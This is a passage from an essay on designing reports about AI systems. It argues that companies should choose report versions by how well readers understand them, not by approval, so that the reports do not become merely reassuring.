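### When testing becomes persuasion

A company could also use reader tests to make its reports more reassuring. It could try ten versions, keep the one that wins the most approvals, and describe the result as tested for clarity. Approval would then be as poor a guide to quality as it was for GPT-4o.

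Even well-meant report designs can include details that reassure readers without helping them understand the system. Bogucka and colleagues added a company's registered address and certifications to their card partly to strengthen readers' "trust and assurance". An address helps someone who wants to complain, but it isn't evidence that a system is safe.

However, more approvals do not prove manipulation. In the mifepristone trial, people who saw the figures gave more right answers and also rated the drug as safer (4.08 out of 5, compared with 3.72 for the plain sheet). They may have learned that the risks were smaller than they had feared. A company can tell whether a report informed or manipulated its readers only if it measures both understanding and approval. If approvals rise while the number of right answers stays the same, the company has made the report more persuasive but not clearer.

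The company should choose between versions of the report by how many questions readers answer correctly, and commit to that rule before the test. It should keep every version it tried, with its scores, where the board and outside reviewers can see them. The best protection against a misleading design is to test a version in which one of the model's results is over its limit, because a report designed to reassure will tend to win approval for the model even then. If many readers approve the model, the company should not use the design, however clear they say it is.
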